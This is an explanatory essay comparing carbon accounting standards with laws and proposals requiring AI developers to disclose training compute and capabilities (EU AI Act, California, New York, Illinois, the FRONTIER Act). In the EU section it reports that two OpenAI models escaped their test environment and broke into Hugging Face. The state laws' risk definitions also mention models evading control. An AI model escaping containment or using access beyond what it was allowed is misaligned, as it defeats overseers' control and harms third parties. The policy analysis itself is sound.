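# Carbon accounting as a model for mandatory disclosure of AI training compute and capabilities

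## How emissions are reported and how training compute is counted

Carbon accounting means calculating how much greenhouse gas an organisation's activities cause and reporting the total, usually once a year. Companies have done this under shared rules since the early 2000s, at first by choice and increasingly because the law requires it. More recently, governments have required, or proposed to require, similar reports from artificial intelligence (AI) developers, covering how much computation they used to train a model and what the finished model can do.

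In reporting both emissions and training compute, someone has to decide what belongs in the total, estimate whatever wasn't metered, and check the result. These shared problems make carbon accounting an obvious model to consider for compute disclosure, but whether it is a good one depends on how each system works.

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol

Most companies that count their emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a private standard. Two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, launched it in 1998 and published its main rulebook, the Corporate Standard, in 2001. The current edition is a revision from 2004. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) lists the main additions since then as a standard for value-chain emissions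 in 2011 and guidance on purchased energy in 2015. GHG Protocol is now working on a full rewrite with the International Organization for Standardization, which has its own carbon accounting standard, and plans a public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

The two non-profits cannot make anyone report, and the standard spread because others adopted it. More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental information in 2025 through CDP, a non-profit disclosure platform, and lawmakers have since built on the same method. The International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes rules for disclosure to investors, tells companies to count emissions under the Corporate Standard. By GHG Protocol's count, more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting the board's climate rules or plan to. California is preparing its own mandatory programme. Most of the legal duties to use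 the counting method came a decade or two after the method itself.

The standard sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, in 15 categories that run from purchased goods to the disposal of sold products. For an industrial bakery, Scope 1 includes emissions from burning gas in the ovens, Scope 2 includes those from generating electricity for the mixers and lights, and Scope 3 includes those from the wheat farm, the hired lorries and the landfill where the wrappers end up. Under the Corporate Standard, companies must report Scopes 1 and 2 but may leave out Scope 3 (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*). Scope 3 is often the largest of the three, and Amin,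 Peacock and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for Developing Carbon Disclosure Legislation*, put it at more than 75% of a business's emissions on average.

Different companies' scopes overlap by design. The farm's Scope 1 emissions are also part of the bakery's Scope 3 emissions, so adding up every company's full total would count many tonnes more than once.

A company also has to decide which subsidiaries and joint ventures to include. The standard offers three methods, based on equity share, financial control or operational control. A company that owns 40% of a refinery run by someone else reports 40% of the refinery's direct emissions under the equity method and none of them under operational control. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Third Edition Standard Development Plan* (2024) lists reducing the three methods to one among the changes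 to consider, to make reports more comparable. The scopes and this choice of method together make up the reporting boundary, the rule for which activities count towards the total.

Few companies measure gas at the chimney. They usually take a record of some activity, such as fuel burned or electricity bought, and multiply it by an emission factor, the emissions assumed per unit of that activity. For electricity, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the formula in one line in EPA's *Indirect Emissions from Purchased Electricity* (2023):

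emissions = electricity purchased × emission factor

Suppose the bakery's utility bills show 1,000 megawatt-hours for the year, which is 1,000,000 kilowatt-hours. The US average factor is about 0.35 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, according to Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid*, a data vendor's copy of an EPA figure for 2023. The product is 350,000 kilograms, or 350 tonnes. ("CO2 equivalent" means that the total includes other gases, such as methane, each weighted by how strongly it warms the climate relative to CO2.)

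Those 350 tonnes are a location-based figure, because the factor is an average for the grid. Companies also report a market-based figure, which depends on the contracts and certificates they have bought. If the bakery bought wind-power certificates for all 1,000 megawatt-hours, its market-based figure could be zero, even though the electricity it physically received would be the same. EPA advises companies to publish both figures and label each.

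Where records are missing, companies estimate the activity as well. A tenant without its own meter may multiply the whole building's electricity use by its share of the floor area. Amin and colleagues rank direct measurement at the source as the most accurate method, followed by recorded activity with an emission factor, then estimated activity with an emission factor. The more accurate methods are harder to use, which is a large part of why emission factors are so widely used.

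Once a company has its total, it may hire an assurance provider, an outside reviewer who states a conclusion about the report. The company asserts that it has calculated its emissions in line with the standard. The reviewer then asks for evidence, such as invoices and the company's data management plan, and looks for material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions large enough to influence a reader's decisions. For limited assurance, the reviewer does lighter checks and reports only that they found no material problems. GHG Protocol's sample wording is "we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made". Reasonable assurance requires checks closer to a financial audit and lets the reviewer state that the figures are fairly stated. Reviewers don't offer absolute assurance because they can't test every input.

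Scope 3 emissions are the hardest for reviewers to check because suppliers and customers, whom the reporting company does not control, hold the evidence. A reviewer may therefore offer a weaker level of assurance or rely on another firm's review of the supplier. The Corporate Standard makes assurance optional, and in its 2024 plan the GHG Protocol only considered requiring it. Some newer laws do require it, including the EU's sustainability reporting directive and California's Senate Bill 253.

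### Company inventories, facility reports and offset credits

Everything above is about company inventories. Two other systems are also called carbon accounting, and people often confuse the three, although they differ in what they count and how the resulting number is used.

A company's emissions inventory covers its whole business and, if it includes Scope 3, emissions from sources the company does not own or control. Its readers are investors, customers and the public. Reporting was voluntary at first and is now mandatory in some jurisdictions. In either case, the total is not capped and does not by itself require the company to pay anything.

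Facility-level reporting covers individual plants and counts mainly their direct emissions. It is mandatory in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), where it determines what operators owe. The EU caps total emissions from the sectors it covers and issues allowances, each covering one tonne. The aim of reporting, according to a European Commission (2022) guide for operators, is that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported". The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* sets out the yearly cycle. Before the year starts, a public authority approves the plant operator's monitoring plan. By 31 March of the following year, the operator submits an emissions report checked by a verifier, which a national body accredits under rules in European Union (2025). By 30 September, the operator hands over enough allowances to cover its emissions. If it falls short, it pays €100, adjusted for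 inflation, for each missing tonne, and the authorities publish its name.

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires industrial facilities that emit 25,000 tonnes or more of CO2 equivalent a year, and most suppliers of fossil fuels, to report to a government register, according to EPA (2025). It does not cap their emissions or make them buy allowances. About 8,200 large emitters must report, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2025) would end reporting for 46 categories of source. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the due date for the 2025 reports from March to 30 October 2026 while the agency worked on the rest of the proposal.

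Offset credits measure the emissions a project is estimated to have prevented. A project developer, such as a landowner who agrees not to fell a forest, estimates how much CO2 would have reached the atmosphere without the project, subtracts what did, and sells the difference as credits. Developers produce credits voluntarily, in order to sell them. No instrument can confirm the amount, because the emissions without the project are hypothetical. The GHG Protocol has a separate rulebook for such projects and keeps the credits out of company totals. If the bakery bought 350 credits, it would still report its 350 tonnes and could mention the credits elsewhere. Cap systems have sometimes accepted credits in place of allowances, but the EU ETS stopped taking international ones in 2021.

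These differences limit what anyone can infer from one system about another. A plant operator in the EU ETS who leaves a tonne of emissions out of a report saves the price of an allowance, but has to follow an approved monitoring plan, have the report checked by an accredited verifier, and pay a fine if caught. A company that understates its Scope 3 emissions saves nothing directly and may never deal with a regulator. In an offset sale, both parties can gain from an inflated number, because the seller earns more revenue and the buyer gets cheap credits. A scandal over forest credits is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of metered fuel data at a power station. Accurate reporting by power stations is also weak evidence that a mandate would make Scope 3 figures accurate.

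### Training runs, FLOP and capability

An AI model of the kind that now concerns regulators is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers set the parameters by feeding the model data, measuring how far its output is from the target output, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. It gains broad knowledge but tends not to give useful responses. Post-training, which turns the model into a product, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and is adjusted based on the score each one receives.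 When the scores come from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would take about 4,400 of these chips twelve weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, because utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, is well below 100%.

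No meter in a data centre measures training compute directly, as one does electricity, so developers estimate it from the model's design or from the hardware used and the hours it ran. The 2023 viewpoint article *Please Report Your Compute* puts training compute at about 700,000 FLOP for the Perceptron, a pioneering learning machine from 1958, and at up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, a difference of almost 20 orders of magnitude.

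Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable because the extra compute allows for more parameters and more training data, both of which improve prediction. Researchers have found that as training compute grows, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve, a regularity they call a scaling law. Lower error tends to go with better performance on tasks people care about, such as writing software, but this relationship is less reliable. Researchers can therefore use a scaling law to forecast a model's error before it is trained, but not to forecast when a model will be able to plan a cyberattack.

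Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Training methods improve each year, so reaching the same capability takes fewer operations. Post-training can also raise capability out of proportion to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements improved capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically used about 1% of the compute of pre-training. Those figures predate the heavy use of compute for reinforcement learning in more recent models, which has made post-training a larger share of total training compute.

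Regulators still adopted compute, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it at little cost and report it as a single number. The developer can estimate the figure before training begins, since it has to book the chips, and calculate it before release, whereas a capability evaluation needs a model to test. Heim and Koessler add that compute correlates with cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers, and that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker model.

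Outsiders can also partly check the figure. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which the provider estimates a customer's total use, which is an upper bound on any single training run the customer carried out there. The provider does not need to see the model or the data. The bound is less informative when a developer spreads its work over several providers, and no outside provider can supply one when a developer uses its own data centres.

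Despite these merits, Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter. Crossing a compute threshold brings a model to the regulator's attention, and evaluations of its capabilities then help decide which precautions it needs. They consider capabilities a better guide to risk than compute, but much harder to measure. Regulators use compute as a proxy because it tracks something they cannot easily observe.

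Lawmakers set the compute thresholds before there was an agreed way to count training compute, whereas in carbon reporting the counting method came first. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring a model's training compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) knew of two published sets of guidelines, one from an industry group and the other a European Commission draft, which differed on what to include.

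### The two systems side by side

A duty to report each large training run resembles the US facility register more than a company inventory. Both the duty and the register are mandatory and apply to single, identifiable sources above a size threshold, and neither sets a payment based on the amount reported. Counting compute, however, is more like compiling a company inventory, where estimates and disputes over what to include are routine. The table therefore draws on both the register and inventories.

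| Part | Carbon reporting | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonne of CO2 equivalent | FLOP |
| Boundary | Scopes 1, 2 and 3 for a company; the site for a facility | Pre-training alone, or all work meant to raise capability before release |
| Estimate | Activity multiplied by an emission factor | Operations implied by the model's design, or chip speed multiplied by time and utilisation |
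| Checker | Assurance provider for a company; accredited verifier in the EU ETS | A regulator, or potentially the cloud provider; no settled equivalent of the assurance provider |
| Threshold | None in the GHG Protocol; 25,000 tonnes a year for US facilities | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP for a model |

The largest difference is in the first row. CO2 mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne from a refinery in Texas warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station in Poland. Companies that report emissions are therefore reporting something very close to the harm itself, whereas a count of FLOPs doesn't measure harm. Training with 10^25 operations could produce a model that helps design weapons or one that forecasts the weather, and Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous while some trained with a great deal are not.

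Much carbon regulation depends on a tonne of emissions having the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. This allows regulators to add tonnes together, cap the total and let companies trade. Training compute can't be added across models in the same way, because ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^25. A factory that halves its emissions also halves its contribution to warming, however it does so, but a developer that halves its training compute by finding a better algorithm may end up with an equally capable and risky model that now falls below the threshold.

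## What AI developers must report today, and what is proposed

Compute thresholds appear in at least four laws. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force as of December 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Members of the US Congress introduced several more bills in 2026.

Depending on the law, a developer may have to publish a document or only send it to a regulator, and the document may cover the compute used, what the model can do, or how the company manages risk. All four laws refer to training compute, but they rarely require developers to report the amount.

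### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The provider, meaning the company that markets the model under its own name, must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption. An annex to the Act gives the number of FLOP as an example of what to record. Providers should therefore have a compute figure on file for most large models on the EU market, but for many of these models they have to share it only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, requests it.

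The public receives less information than authorities do. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also give companies that build products on the model separate documents covering its intended tasks, technical specifications and training data. The Commission does not list training compute among the contents of the summary or these documents. Providers of free and open-source models may not have to keep the documentation for authorities if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, but this exemption does not apply to models that count as posing systemic risk.

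The Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk applies to cumulative training compute, which includes more than pre-training, though exactly what counts is disputed. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers can estimate compute before a run, the deadline can fall well before training ends. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In practice this means an estimate of its compute, which the Commission therefore receives without having to request it.

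In the notification, a provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The compute threshold therefore works much like the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended.

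The extra duties concern capabilities and safety practices. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, or by other means that they must justify. Most of the information goes to the regulator or stays on file. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list would only name the models, without giving the compute used to train them.

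The Commission published guidelines interpreting these rules in July 2025. It must adjust the threshold when technological change makes that necessary, and its guidance still listed 10^25 FLOP in April 2026. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the main changes as later dates for high-risk AI systems and a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models was still set to begin on 2 August 2026.

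Those providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents, evaluate a model directly and order a company to correct a failing.

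The AI Office has begun enforcement by sending companies formal requests for information. The first went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had not published their training summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office.

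On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His statement describes the Commission's powers more accurately than its practice so far. The mildest of those powers is a request for information. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

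An episode from the same month, July, suggests how much a regulator can miss. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports. It is unclear whether the Act's duty to report incidents covered those models. If it did, the duty had been in force for almost a year but could not be enforced with fines.

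### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

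All three laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

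The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage the risks of their models. It must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

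When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers have to include little beyond the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These summaries are the closest the law comes to requiring capability disclosure. But each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, so readers may not be able to compare results across companies. In carbon accounting, the GHG Protocol at least gives companies common categories for reporting emissions.

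Other information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries matter because a company may run its strongest model for months before releasing it, and the transparency report is not due until release. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California exempts these filings from public records requests, although from 2027 the Office must produce an anonymised report on incidents each year.

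California relies on the threat of penalties more than on routine checks, and does not require anyone to audit the published documents. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or file, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report violations. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argue that California still needs to strengthen the organisations able to evaluate models.

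New York and Illinois built on the same text, with these differences:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published | Framework; transparency reports | Framework; transparency reports | Framework; transparency reports; redacted audit report |
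| Filed with the state | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a disclosure statement every year |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

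New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its main addition is a registration duty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the Act does not require it to list models or compute. The office will publish the names of companies that file and charge them for its running costs.

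The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. This might let New York require a compute figure without a new statute, but the office does not have to use this power.

Illinois went furthest on verification by requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the audit rule the first state requirement of its kind. New York's legislature had passed a similar rule, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois rule does not take effect until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms, so nobody yet knows how the audits will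 work in practice.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require each large developer to hire an auditor, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor would see the unredacted documents and report on the company's internal controls and on whether it substantially complied with the publication and framework rules. A carbon assurance reviewer checks an emissions total, but the Illinois auditor would have no reported compute total to check and would instead check the company's conduct against its own written commitments.

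The developer calculates whether its model is above 10^26 operations, and none of these measures establishes who confirms the result. A developer that concludes its model is below the threshold files nothing, so the state never sees the estimate. The US register of industrial emissions has a similar gap for plants below 25,000 tonnes, but plants above that threshold at least report how much they emit.

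California's legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to act on them.

### The lapsed federal rule

The states' threshold has a federal origin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models.

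In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this a regular requirement. A company would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to anyone who acquired a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that level would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

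After a notification, the Bureau would have sent the company questions about its training activities, its security, who held the model's parameters, and the results of its safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal combined reporting on compute activity and capability in one confidential process, and it came closer than any current US law to a register of training runs. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the 10^26 figure but not the quarterly notifications.

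### Bills and proposals of 2026

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and lists no later action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but adds tiers based largely on spending. A large developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A very large developer would be one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A well-funded start-up with low revenue could therefore avoid the states' heavier duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue, but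 still fall within the Act's tiers.

The bill's duties resemble those in the state laws. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports. Large ones would also publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it, and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Very large developers would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions are good enough. When a developer blacks out part of a published document, the Under Secretary would receive the full version, which California's law does not require. The transparency report and the registration would cover many details of the model and the company, but the bill does not require either to include a training compute figure.

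The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. At each review, the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Cheaper hardware could justify raising the threshold, because more companies would cross the old one, while better algorithms could justify lowering it, because capable models would need less compute. If the Under Secretary found dangerous models just below 10^26, he or she would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

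The bill would displace much of the state legislation. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last up to 90 days unless renewed.

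Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June 2026, focuses on capabilities instead of compute. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover after consulting developers and other experts. This avoids writing a compute threshold into the statute, but developers would not know whether the law covered them until the department set its criteria. A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced in September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports.

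In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A compute total would reveal little about this, because it records how many operations a training run used, not who or what designed it.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills are converging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act follows this trend. US lawmakers have mostly moved towards reports on how developers manage risk, and away from the regular reports on large training runs that the Commerce Department once planned.

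### Which laws require a compute figure

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it in Europe and the United States. Under the EU AI Act, it must record its training compute in the technical documentation and support its notification to the Commission with an estimate of it. In California, it must publish a framework and a transparency report and file risk summaries, but it does not have to state how much compute it used. The same will be true in New York and Illinois once their laws apply. A competitor that uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission but has no obligations under the three state laws.

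Of the four laws, only the EU AI Act requires a compute figure. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law use compute only to determine who is covered, as the FRONTIER Act would. Under the EU AI Act, providers give the figure to the regulator or keep it on file, but don't have to publish it.

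## The case for counting compute the way companies count carbon

People who see carbon accounting as a model think the three state laws leave out the number that would be easiest to collect, which is training compute. They argue that emissions reporting worked because companies had a unit they could measure, a common standard for counting it and, eventually, a legal duty to report the total. Investors can often check a claim that a company is cutting its emissions against a figure the company calculated under published rules, but they usually have to take a developer's word that a new model falls below a legal threshold, as does everyone else.

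CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that money, energy and carbon all have accounting standards, but compute has no generally accepted one. This makes it hard to compare companies, and sometimes even two divisions of one company keep records that don't match. CSET wants standards bodies to work with the large companies that already track their compute and turn those companies' practices into a standard.

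Supporters also argue that compute is easier to count than carbon. Joel Christoph writes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), "Compute is metered, logged and billed." Cloud providers track their customers' use by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers also largely have the data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

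The providers meter chip time, however, while the laws use FLOP, so someone still has to estimate utilisation. A million hours on Nvidia A100 chips come to about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation is 40%. The developer can at least monitor its own chips, whereas the bakery can't inspect the power stations that supply it. But a bill for a million chip-hours doesn't show which of those hours went into a particular model.

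There would also be few reports to check. Only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do them once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A register of those runs would be tiny compared with the US register of industrial emissions.

### Seven rules for the count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting compute and development cost. They want rules that developers can't easily game, that don't discourage safety work, and that companies in different countries can apply in the same way. They take no position on where a threshold should be or what should happen when a model crosses it.

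The broadest principle is to count every technical resource that a project uses up. This includes data preparation, testing, abandoned training runs, and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from (a technique called distillation). Staff time and chip purchases don't count. The aim is to close loopholes, since a developer that wants a low total will move work into whatever category is exempt. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose published cost for one model left out the teacher. The nearest equivalent in carbon accounting is an inventory that includes the optional Scope 3 emissions.

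Others who want a standard would count less of the compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls for clear rules on measuring training compute but would leave out discarded branches of development, an omission that Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre would count every calculation that could have affected the model's output. This includes teacher models and data preparation, but not trials that people rejected.

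Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and keeps the best one. The developer's total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP under the broad principle, which is above the threshold in the three state laws, but only 2 × 10^25 under Aguirre's method, which is well below it.

The second principle is to exclude open resources that already exist. A developer that downloads a free model or dataset would not have to count the compute behind it, partly because reliable records often don't exist and partly because everyone else can download it too. A developer could abuse this rule by publishing a half-finished model and then leaving its compute out of the count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

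In carbon accounting, a bakery's Scope 3 total includes emissions from growing its wheat, even if the farm kept no records, because those emissions still warm the planet. A compute count, by contrast, is more useful if it excludes the compute used to train openly available models, so that it shows what a developer has added to the capabilities anyone can already obtain. But under this exclusion, a developer could fine-tune a very powerful open model and report almost nothing, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may want a special rule for such cases.

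Developers could also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the count doesn't penalise them for it. This includes removing child abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. The developer would have to justify each exclusion by showing that the work didn't also make the model more capable, though safety work and capability work are often hard to separate. Carbon accounting has no similar exemption. If the bakery runs fans to protect its workers from flour dust, the electricity counts in full.

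Another principle is that developers could make reasonable estimates where they can't practically get exact figures. For example, a company that pays to query a competitor's model rarely knows how much compute each answer took, but could estimate it from the price. The bakery similarly uses emission factors to estimate its emissions.

In return, the developer would have to produce an itemised report that gives reasons for each estimate and exemption and that an auditor can check. The report would help officials spot problems and give companies a reason to be careful. The closest carbon equivalent is the monitoring plan in the EU ETS, although there the authority approves the method before the year starts.

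The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and to apply the rules when a developer crosses either one. Otherwise a developer could substitute one for the other, since generating training data by machine costs much less than paying people to write it but takes a lot of compute. A cost threshold also helps when compute records are missing or false, because auditors can still check what the company paid.

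The state laws also combine compute with money, but in the opposite way, because a developer can avoid most of the duties by staying below either the compute or the revenue threshold. Carbon accounting has no second unit, though readers can check a company's market-based figure for emissions from electricity against its location-based one.

The last principle is to update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because AI methods change quickly. Carbon accounting has changed far more slowly, and companies still use the 2004 edition of the Corporate Standard. This slow pace helps readers compare a company's figures over many years. If regulators changed the compute rules twice a year, they would need to recalculate older figures to keep them comparable.

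### From single models to a company's whole compute budget

The seven principles produce a total for each model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) is closer to a company emissions inventory, because it covers all the compute a developer uses. It proposes that companies regularly report how they divide compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports.

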